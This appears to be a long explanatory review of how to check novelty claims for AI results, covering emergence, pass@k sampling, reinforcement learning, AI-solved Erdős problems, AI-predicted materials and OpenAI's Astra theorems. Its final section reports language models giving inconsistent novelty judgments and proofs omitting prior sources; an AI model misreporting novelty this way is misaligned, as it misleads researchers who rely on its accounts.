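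Comparing a model's performance with and without examples in the prompt also helps. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 words with a random punctuation mark or space inserted between the letters and asked it to recover them. It succeeded 8% of the time with no examples and 67% with 100. They thought this suggested that it was learning the task from the prompt, since few people would write such things on the web, although they could not be certain that nobody had. Examples can also merely remind a model of something it learned in training, so a large improvement doesn't prove that it learned the task from the prompt, though it is some evidence.

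## Searching earlier and smaller models

Checking a claim that no earlier or smaller model behaved in some way means searching those models' behaviour for a precedent. Nobody recorded most of that behaviour, but anyone who still has access to an old model can run it again. It is hard to know when to stop searching, because a model that has failed a thousand times may succeed on the next attempt.

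### Abilities that seem to switch on

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. This is the most common definition in academic papers, according to a 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached 13 billion parameters, and they needed 175 billion for four- and five-digit sums.

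An ability that no model has shown so far may require only a larger model. In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design, later did better than guessing, with no major change to either.

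Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in ability from smaller to larger models come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task takes five steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the model gets credit with probability *p*⁵.

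| Chance of getting each step right | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The models in this table improve by the same amount from each row to the next, making steadily fewer wrong steps. If we counted only completely correct answers, we would see almost none in the first two rows and a steep rise after the third.

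Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong characters instead of wrong answers, the sudden rises became gradual. When they added more test problems, every model they tried, down to one with 350 million parameters, scored above chance even when only fully correct answers counted. The second result matters more for a claim of novelty, because it shows that the small models had been getting a few of these problems right all along, but earlier tests had too few questions to show it. A model in the table's second row would get every question wrong on a 100-question test about 78% of the time.

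They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most of the tests may have used those scores anyway. Better evidence comes from rescoring the same outputs. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, but these disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities a model gives to the options are from the correct answer.

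Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring answers by exact match could hide gradual improvement. They considered this at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require the model to get a long answer entirely right.

Some jumps remain under smoother scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models at successive stages of training on two sets of exam questions. Even on the Brier score, the models began to improve only after their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that they therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. This affects which older models a claimant should test. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher,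 another large model, and used a similar amount of computation in training. Both beat guessing on a broad set of exam questions, so a claimant who tested only the smaller models in Gopher's own family would have missed Chinchilla.

Luck in training can also make an ability look absent. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. On an addition task, their results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. Developers rarely train a large model twice, so if large models behave similarly, a smaller model's failure may reflect one unlucky training run.

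Sometimes the smaller model cannot do the task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. In such a case, nobody needs to search the smaller model's outputs for a precedent.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) adds a case in which several continuous measures jumped together. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. According to the review, it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

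Even a real threshold does not establish novelty. It may separate an earlier model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts from a later model that succeeds half the time. The earlier model's single success is a precedent if the claim is that no earlier model has ever done this.

### Sampling as a search

Sampling answers from an old model is a way to search its behaviour, and the coverage of this search is unusually easy to calculate. If a behaviour occurs at a rate *r*, then *n* independent samples will all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 samples on average, this probability is 0.90 with 1,000 samples and 0.37 with 10,000. It takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

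If a model fails all *n* attempts, the rule of three puts its success rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 8,192 failures, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the exact limit in *The Invisible Leash* as 0.037%, or about 1 in 2,700. No number of failures can show that the rate is zero. As they point out, a language model normally gives every token some probability, and therefore every possible answer. Anyone claiming that a model lacks an answer therefore has to choose a rate low enough to count as absence and draw enough samples to rule out anything higher.

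The rate also depends on sampling settings. Wu and colleagues used a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, up to about 5% of the total probability. Some answers the model could otherwise give would never appear, however many samples they drew.

Small models can do surprisingly well with many attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave problems from programming contests to Gemma-2B, a small Google model. It solved 0.02% of them with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Some of that 57% is probably luck, because a correct guess counts when only the final answer is checked. A program that has to pass a series of tests is much harder to guess. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps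 because they had trained on less code.

Researchers usually report such results as pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Making exactly *k* attempts at each problem would give a noisy estimate. They therefore draw a larger number of samples, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate the chance that *k* samples picked at random from the *n* would include a correct one:

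pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no correct sample. If 2 of 100 samples are correct, the fraction for *k* = 10 is 0.81, and pass@10 is 0.19. The reported score is the average over all the problems. A simpler method would treat 2% as the true rate and calculate 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 0.18, but this underestimates pass@10 on average.

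The formula gives no information about attempts beyond those the researchers made. If all *n* samples are wrong, it gives zero for every *k* up to *n*, whether the model would succeed once in a million attempts or never. The average can also hide changes in which problems a model solves. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, a model solved 12 of 50 language problems before further training and 12 after it, but only 10 of the problems were the same. A claim about a particular problem therefore needs the results for that problem.

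### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Researchers have used pass@*k* to try to settle whether reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, gives the model new abilities. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1, a model it had trained this way to reason, and reported an "aha moment". *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a moment when models "spontaneously develop self-reflection capabilities". The natural comparison record for this claim is the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning.

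*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that several groups soon found self-reflection in base models, and adds an example from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. While working on a contest problem about what the residents of a town own, the model arrived at a negative number of residents, wrote that "there is an error in our calculations" and started again. It restarted a second time before reaching the correct answer, 73.

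This is a good precedent for self-reflection but a doubtful one for solving the problem, because two of the model's mistakes cancelled out. It added four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later subtracted 805 instead of 905.

Yue and colleagues mainly found that base models match or overtake their versions trained with reinforcement learning when both get enough attempts. With one attempt per problem, Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2% of a set of olympiad-level test problems before this training and 25.1% after it. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 69.1% and the trained one 68.3%. Training for three times as long raised the one-attempt score to 28.3% but lowered the 256-attempt score to 63.9%. The base model also solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest. Another trained version of it solved 19, all among those 23.

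Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound argument for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25.

They concluded that the base models could already produce everything the trained models did. Their evidence for so broad a claim is limited. They measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers for only two AIME problems. Among about 50 listed programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had not.

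There is a reason to expect reinforcement learning to add little. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain it using GRPO, a common training method. GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives attempt *i* an advantage of

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) / (σ + ε)

where *rᵢ* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *r̄* and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. So each step can strengthen only what the model already does now and then. Many steps together may still take it a long way, because success on easier problems can lead to occasional success on harder ones.

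The developers of ProRL, a longer form of reinforcement learning, replied to the sceptics. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), they reported that ProRL extended what a model could do on tasks where the base model was weak, such as certain puzzles made of letters. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, then gave its base model many more attempts. The base model solved none of the dice puzzles with four attempts each, 48% with 1,024, and all of them with 8,192. The ProRL model needed only 32 attempts each to solve them all. On boxnet, another type of puzzle, the gap remained after 16,384 attempts, when the base model had solved 35% and the ProRL model 49%.

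Across 3,404 other questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its base model never did, and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. At these sample sizes, an automatic checker's rare mistakes can add false successes to either model's count. The base model had also already learned from R1's answers, so the comparison can show what ProRL added but not what reinforcement learning had added before that.

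The clearest case of a new ability comes from Sun and colleagues. They turned a 2010 computer game about sorting robots into puzzles in a programming language they designed, so contamination is very unlikely. The small model Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps after that change, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved the whole family.

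After 128 failures on a single puzzle, the model's success rate on it could still be as high as 2.3%. But the model failed 128 times on each of 100 test puzzles, and those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 1 in 4,300. Partial credit worked, so the model could evidently write programs that passed some of the tests. Writing one that passed them all seems to have been new, or at least extremely rare.

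The result is less certain for language models that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that take two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first. Of 100 such questions, the trained model solved 5 that the base model had not solved in 64 attempts, and failed 1 that the base model had solved. Zhai and colleagues call this a substantial expansion. However, the same model gained 3 mathematics problems and lost 3 without any training in mathematics, so gaining 5 search questions and losing 1 could easily be chance.

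*AuXSpec* (2026) tested models on writing formal descriptions of what a program should do. With up to 256 attempts at each problem, 33 of about 300 problems were solved only by the trained model, and 1 only by its starting model. Chance cannot explain this difference. But the starting model was still catching up, as the gap in the share of problems solved narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256.

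| Study | Starting model | Test | Attempts per problem | Solved only after training | Solved only before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 30 contest problems | 1,024 | 0 | 4 |
| Wu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,404 mixed questions | Up to 8,192 | 48 | 175 |
| Zhai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 two-search questions | 64 | 5 | 1 |
| *AuXSpec* | AuXSpec-27B-SFT | About 300 program descriptions | 256 | 33 | 1 |
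| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 100 robot-sorting puzzles | 128 | 100 | 0 |

The three studies in which training added more than it removed also gave the starting model the fewest attempts. They also used different kinds of task, so the number of attempts may not explain the result. But ProRL's starting model solved only 32% of the dice puzzles in 128 attempts at each. A researcher who stopped there would have credited ProRL with a new ability on the other 68%, but the starting model solved all of those with more attempts.

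Reports from 2026 still give mixed results. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the one-attempt score of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points, while its 64-attempt score fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That fall may be a single problem, since solving 20 and then 19 problems out of 30 would give those scores. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the 256-attempt score by an average of 0.5 points across five models. Their method raised it by 9.8 points, but it also gave each model about 20 worked solutions from a teacher in each of three rounds, so the teacher may have supplied some of what was new to the model.

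On this evidence, reinforcement learning on familiar mathematics mostly makes a model succeed more often at problems it could already solve. It can probably add abilities on unfamiliar tasks, especially when training gives partial credit. The strength of a claim that it added an ability in a particular case depends on how thoroughly researchers searched the starting model for that ability.

### What would count as absence

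Anyone claiming that an earlier model lacked a behaviour should report the number of samples, the prompts, and how they tried to elicit it. The number of samples needed depends on the claim. If a new model does something in 30% of attempts, 100 failures by the old one are enough to show a large difference, since they put its rate below about 3%. Showing that the old model practically never does it, say less than once in 10,000 attempts, takes about 30,000 failures. If the new model does it only once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 failures by the old one are almost no evidence of a difference, because the new model would also usually fail 1,000 times in a row.

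Those 30,000 failures are evidence only about the prompt that produced them. GPT-5 Pro missed the symmetries of an equation until its prompt included a simpler equation, and more samples of the first prompt might never have revealed them. So it makes sense to start with many prompts and take few samples of each. About 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that a prompt brings out 1% of the time, so 30,000 samples are enough to test 100 prompts this way. If none of them produces the behaviour, the claimant can take another 30,000 samples of the most promising prompt.

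The prompts should give the old model every advantage. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, to keep the comparison with the trained models fair. A search for a precedent has a different aim and should include them. It should also accept right answers in the wrong format. When Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's base model, it often wrote fractions in a notation that the checker did not recognize. They had to clarify the instructions and convert the answers to avoid counting some successes as failures.

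Light finetuning can reveal abilities that prompting does not. A smaller model may have the skill that a task needs but struggle to work out the task from examples in its prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes a study by Lu and colleagues that attributes supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) mentions work from 2024 in which researchers finetuned smaller models to shift the point at which an ability emerges. Wei and colleagues describe a similar case. Finetuning on instructions had seemed to help only very large models, with about 68 billion parameters, but another team soon produced the same behaviour in smaller models of a different design.

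Finetuning can teach a model the behaviour as well as reveal it. Sun and colleagues' model went from 0% to 100% through training, and nobody would call that a precedent in the original model. A cautious claimant can finetune the old model on a few dozen examples that show the format and the type of task but not the behaviour. If the behaviour then appears, the old model probably had most of what it needed. If it appears only after training on examples of the behaviour, the claimant can finetune a much weaker model on the same examples. If the weaker model then shows the behaviour too, the examples are probably teaching it.

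*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks on a claim of emergence, which is stronger if it holds under different scores, prompts and subsets of the test, and if someone can identify the internal mechanism responsible.

All of these searches require access to the old model, because outsiders who can't run it can't add new samples. Schaeffer and colleagues could run new tests on GPT-3 because OpenAI still offered it to the public. For other model families, they had to rely on published results and outputs.

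## Searching the scientific literature

To check whether a scientific result is new, people usually search the published literature. Outsiders can read old papers even if they cannot run an old model. Finding the right paper is difficult, because the people who wrote it may not have known that it answered the question at hand.

### Seven hundred problems marked open

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on the Gemini model, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. Aletheia's built-in checker kept 212 of its answers as potentially correct. The team's mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of these, judging 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. The team sorted the other 13, which correctly answered the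 intended questions, into four categories.

| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found the first known solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial solution | Found the first known solution to one part | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Found a solution that people later located in the literature | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | Found somebody else's published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

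Only the first two categories are claims of novelty, and together they contain four problems. The team had once counted nine, but the count fell to five as the team and outside experts worked through the literature, and to four after the paper came out. No problem was dropped because of a mathematical mistake. The slowest part of the project was finding out whether solutions already existed and whether they answered the intended question.

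These figures give rough starting odds for this kind of claim, which the medical studies could not do. At least 9 of the 13 correct answers (69%) had a precedent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 39% to 91%, but 0.7 looks like a realistic starting probability that a correct AI answer to an obscure open problem has a precedent. Aletheia, the team and the outside experts had found eight of the nine precedents before publication, so their combined coverage was at best about 0.89. It was lower if any of the four remaining problems has a precedent that nobody has found.

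Problem 652 follows immediately from a theorem published in 1998, which Aletheia cited with the wrong date and exponents. The team's experts thought that none of the four solutions would merit a research paper and that some were at the level of student exercises. They also thought it plausible that people had discovered all four years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and never published them. The solutions would then be new to the published literature even though some mathematicians already knew them.

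### Solutions in unlikely places

In Problem 1089, Erdős asked how many points in *d*-dimensional space it takes to guarantee at least *n* different distances between them. Aletheia proved that, for *n* ≥ 2, this number divided by *d*ⁿ⁻¹ approaches 1/(*n* − 1)! as *d* grows. Bannai and Bannai had already answered the question in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. A search for papers that mention Erdős's question would probably have missed theirs.

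Problem 397 is about central binomial coefficients, numbers such as 6, 20 and 70 that count the ways to choose half of a set. It asks whether there are only finitely many cases in which a product of some of them equals a product of others. Aletheia found an infinite family, which begins with

20 × 70 × C(100, 50) = 6 × 924 × C(98, 49)

Another group later found the same family with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. The problem then turned out to be almost identical to a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone on a contest forum had complained that the question was "too easy". A search of research journals would not have covered either the test or the forum.

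Some problems were answered before they were posed. Marshall Hall gave a counterexample to problem 707 in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. The answer to problem 333 follows immediately from a theorem that Erdős had published earlier with Newman. People on social media briefly celebrated GPT-5.2 Pro for solving problem 333, until Feng's team, which knew about the theorem from Aletheia's answer, corrected them. Researchers often search by starting from the paper that poses a question and following the papers that cite it, but this finds only papers written after the question was posed.

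The team counted a 2014 blog post by the mathematician Adam Sheffer as a precedent for problem 659. Its construction is essentially the same as Aletheia's, but the post doesn't cover one of the arrangements of points that a full solution has to exclude. With a stricter rule for what counts as a precedent, the team could have kept problem 659 on its list of new results, raising the total from four to five.

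The last precedent found was for part of problem 935. The powerful part of a number is what remains after removing every prime that divides it only once. The question is whether the powerful part of *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) can be arbitrarily large compared with *n*². Aletheia chose *n* = 8*y*² with *n* + 1 = *x*², so that the first two factors are equal to their own powerful parts and their product is slightly more than *n*². It then showed that *n* + 2 can be divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime. After the team published this, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that he had posted the same construction on Bloom's site on November 20, 2025, less than two weeks before Aletheia's run. He had posted it under problem 367, which is almost the same question.

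The reasoning logs showed that Aletheia had not opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the underlying model's training data. Together, these facts are about the strongest evidence of independent rediscovery one could expect. The evidence for problem 1089 is much weaker. Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper, but it mentioned the sequel many times in its logs. Feng and colleagues therefore think this is very likely a case of what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without crediting the source.

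In these researchers' experience, results by human mathematicians very rarely turn out to be old in this way. They offer no count, and Guruswami and Gopalan's bound came close to being an exception. They attribute the difference to many of the AI solutions being so simple that nobody would have paid attention if a person had found them. This simplicity makes the searcher's job harder. A simple solution is more likely to have occurred to someone before, which raises the starting odds of a precedent. It is also less likely to have its own paper with a descriptive title, so a search is more likely to miss it.

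### Known materials under new descriptions

Chemists, unlike mathematicians, have a large database of known results. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database has about 200,000 entries, and a program can compare a predicted crystal with all of them. However, the program may miss a match if the database describes the same crystal differently.

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in every direction. In an ordered compound, each position in the pattern holds one element, while in a disordered compound, two or more elements share some of the positions at random. The usual calculations can handle only ordered patterns, so they may represent a known disordered compound as an ordered one, which can look like a new material.

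In November 2023 the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, announced that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 that computers had predicted. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined these and two more that the laboratory had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. They argued that A-Lab had misidentified most of the products and had made the others correctly, but that those were already known. About two thirds of the products were probably known disordered versions of the ordered compounds that A-Lab was trying to make.

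A-Lab's rule for novelty had made this mistake likely. The team chose targets that the Materials Project, a public database, marked as "theoretical", meaning that the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database did not contain them. But the Materials Project has no disordered compounds, and the other database lacks many that chemists know about. If a target's only precedent was a disordered version, the rule would almost certainly miss it. The rule also missed three other compounds that chemists had reported after the prediction team copied the database but before the A-Lab paper appeared.

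Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, replied that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, so it wasn't new to the platform either. They reanalysed the measurements by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. The article's abstract, which originally reported "41 novel compounds", now reports 36 compounds and omits the word "novel".

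The two teams still disagree about what A-Lab made, in part because the corrected count includes partially disordered versions of the targets. In the correction, the A-Lab team largely concedes the point about novelty by comparing the materials with a much smaller record than the scientific literature. A material can easily be new to a prediction program, so the corrected claim is far weaker than the one most readers would have taken from the original.

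A similar problem arose with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures, even though the search was more thorough. Its developers compared its predictions with a reference set that included the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database. In January 2025 they reported making one of the new compounds, TaCr₂O₆, in a disordered form. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that this form has the same structure as a tantalum chromium oxide that chemists first reported in 1971. The known compound was in the reference set, and three ordered versions of it were in the training data.

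Juelsholt blames the failure on how MatterGen handles disorder and on the fact that chemists can describe the same crystal in different ways. The ordered prediction has a repeating unit three times as long as the known compound's. Even the disordered form that the developers reported looks different at first, because its oxygen atoms have different coordinates. Rotating one of the structures by 90 degrees lines up the oxygen atoms to within the measurement error.

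The developers could still argue that the exact composition was new, and Juelsholt agrees that nobody had reported it. Tantalum makes up a third of the metal atoms in the predicted compound, compared with half in the known one. But chemists already knew that the structure forms with any share of tantalum from zero to about 65%, so anyone could name many unreported compositions in that range. A particular composition might still be a worthwhile discovery if it had unusually good properties. MatterGen's developers had been looking for a very hard material, but their sample was easier to compress than the known compound, which is superhard.

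Juelsholt analyzed the developers' own measurements and concluded that they hadn't made the mixture they predicted. Tantalum made up about 43% of the metal atoms in the sample, which is closer to its share in the known compound than to its predicted share. Juelsholt warns that this figure may also be wrong, because the developers did not describe their instrument. Juelsholt also looked through MatterGen's other published predictions and identified no more known compounds, apart from some iron oxides that the developers had already said were probably disordered. So this case doesn't show that most of MatterGen's predictions were already known.

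Searching the databases isn't enough even for ordered compounds. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 predicted compounds after using databases to exclude known ones. Eight formed an ordered structure with the intended composition. A more thorough literature search later showed that chemists had already reported three of the eight, and that a 1974 paper had listed the composition of a fourth without giving its structure. One of the three was already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, but the Materials Project had marked it as "theoretical", the same label A-Lab had relied on.

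Di Gianluca and colleagues found no earlier report of three others, which contain platinum. They also describe an earlier project by Gautier and colleagues, who studied a single chemical family of 483 possible compositions and first established that 400 were unreported. Gautier's team then tried to make 16 predicted compounds, and 15 formed as predicted. Computer predictions can therefore lead to new materials, and it probably helped that the team was working in a family chemists understood well.

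### New theorems with older ingredients

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an early version of the company's Astra model. It said the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that mathematicians soon found recent work behind two of the results.

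One result concerns groups, which are collections of operations, such as rotations, that can be combined and undone. A group is called sofic if finite networks can approximate it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra proved that at least one is not. Fournier-Facio pointed out in *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (2026) that the proof builds on a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun and a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom.

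According to the Rényi Institute, where Kun is a researcher, the proof builds on two earlier results. Kun had shown that, for groups with a certain rigidity, the approximating networks break up into tightly connected pieces after a small adjustment. Kun and Thom had shown that if a good approximation consists of a single such piece, then any group that commutes with the rigid one can be approximated in a stronger sense. Astra found a way to match the pieces with one another and extract a single one, so that Kun and Thom's theorem applied. It then chose a commuting group that cannot be approximated in the stronger sense, so the whole group must be non-sofic.

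Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, tested which part of the proof was essential by replacing some of it. Astra had built its group from an algebraic structure called a Leavitt algebra. On the evening of the announcement, Fournier-Facio posted a different construction that avoided Leavitt algebras, used only facts he had known two days earlier, and kept Astra's main technical criterion. Since fairly standard methods could replace the rest, he concluded that the criterion was the key novelty. He thought even the criterion was new mostly in its statement, which experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved but might never have thought of.

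The other result is a tighter limit on how densely balls can fill space in very high dimensions. Astra's proof applies the Mellin transform, a standard way of rewriting a function, to Cohn–Elkies functions, which mathematicians use to prove such limits. OpenAI's document presented this as the first new idea in the proof. Miller (2026) reported in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* that it had already appeared in his 2016 paper. When he typed "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" into Google, the 2016 paper was the first result, though an hour later OpenAI's new document ranked above it.

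Miller's search was a fair test even though he knew what he was looking for, because the search terms are just the names of the two things the proof combines. Anyone checking whether the combination was new could have typed them. Miller also argued that Astra must have learned the idea from his paper in training. The search can't establish that, since Astra might have rediscovered the idea, but the idea was old either way. Miller did not dispute the result itself, which he said had deeply impressed him.

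OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It promised "small updates" to the paper. On August 3, according to Fournier-Facio, it withdrew the claim that there had been no progress for a decade. Most readers would have taken that claim to mean that the field had been stuck, which was not true. However, the two papers from 2016 were already about ten years old, so only the 2019 paper clearly contradicts the claim. OpenAI could also have replied that Kun and Thom had not proved that any group is non-sofic, and so had made no progress on "the main result".

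A third result also started from earlier work. In some games, two players who share quantum particles must give coordinated answers without communicating. Astra proved that their chance of winning many copies of such a game at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. Henry Yuen had proved a slower, polynomial fall in 2016. In a post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, he wrote that Astra's proof "starts from where my paper left off". A fourth result gives new lower limits on the number of steps needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) report in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* that reviewers accepted the proof but recognized its general methods as established.

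| Result | What seems to be new | What was older |
|---|---|---|
| Some group is non-sofic | The theorem and its main criterion | Theorems by Kun (2016) and by Kun and Thom (2019) |
| Balls in high dimensions cannot fill more than a certain share of space | The tighter limit | Use of the Mellin transform (2016) |
| The chance of winning many quantum games falls exponentially | The exponential rate and the techniques for reaching it | Yuen's partial result and approach (2016) |
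| The permanent takes at least a certain number of steps to compute | The limits and constructions specific to the permanent | The general methods |

All four theorems appear to be new. That is much easier to defend than the claim that every idea in a proof is new, which would require a separate search for each idea. If a proof uses ten ideas, and each still has an independent 10% chance of having a precedent after a search, the chance that at least one has a precedent is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

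Checking a proof by computer doesn't help with any of this. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a program can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but people still have to compare that statement with the published theorem, and the theorem with the announcement's description of it.

Publishing a result can also help uncover precedents if readers can reach the people responsible for it. Fournier-Facio put his name and email address on his note, and within about two weeks other mathematicians had pointed out missing citations and an earlier source for one of the connections he described. He and Miller complained that OpenAI's document gave no such address. Miller tried other ways of reaching the company but had received no reply by August 16.

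The October 2026 release was far larger, with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch, so the withdrawals are not evidence about novelty. At least one manuscript, number 252, used an idea related to earlier work. In *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026), Sandhu and Thom simplify and extend its argument, and they thank the mathematician Ian Agol for pointing out that an earlier paper by Dvir is relevant to the crucial step.

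Sandhu had obtained the first version of their result from an AI system on October 7, one day after OpenAI released the manuscripts, and another team reached a similar result independently. Because AI systems can work this fast, a precedent may be only a few days old, so a searcher needs to report the date of the search. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), which also builds on the October manuscripts, is a good example. It gives the search date, October 14, and names the preprint servers and other sites searched, including the question site MathOverflow and OpenAI's catalogue, with the period covered for some of them. It lists the theorems and corollaries for which the search found no earlier statement, and discloses that OpenAI's published reasoning trace already contains the approach behind one of the theorems.

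This search focused on recent work, which makes sense for theorems that depend on manuscripts about a week old. It would be more likely to miss an older paper that proved the same theorems in another way. Readers can judge that risk because they know where and when the researchers looked. The researchers could also have estimated their coverage, for example by checking whether the same queries found Sandhu and Thom's note and other recent papers on the subject.

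### Language models as searchers

Aletheia and GPT-5 both found forgotten solutions to problems on Bloom's list. But a model that can find old papers does not necessarily look for them while writing a proof, or mention the ones it has encountered. Astra's proof, for example, appeared publicly without a citation that a single Google search would have found.

People also ask chatbots directly whether an idea is new. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested how well they answer, using 40 research questions from papers newly accepted by a conference on language models. The papers had appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind excluded each question's own paper from the search results. Six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic first answered each question as they would for a researcher. Then, in a new session, they gave a yes-or-no judgment based on the papers they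 had found for the first answer.

GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. For all six systems, these two figures differed by 30 to 90 percentage points. The systems usually called a question open but described related papers as having covered most of it. They rarely said outright that someone had already studied it. One question was whether a model can use a few of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol answered "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open". The paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history. When asked for a yes-or-no judgment, GPT-6 Sol said the question was unstudied.

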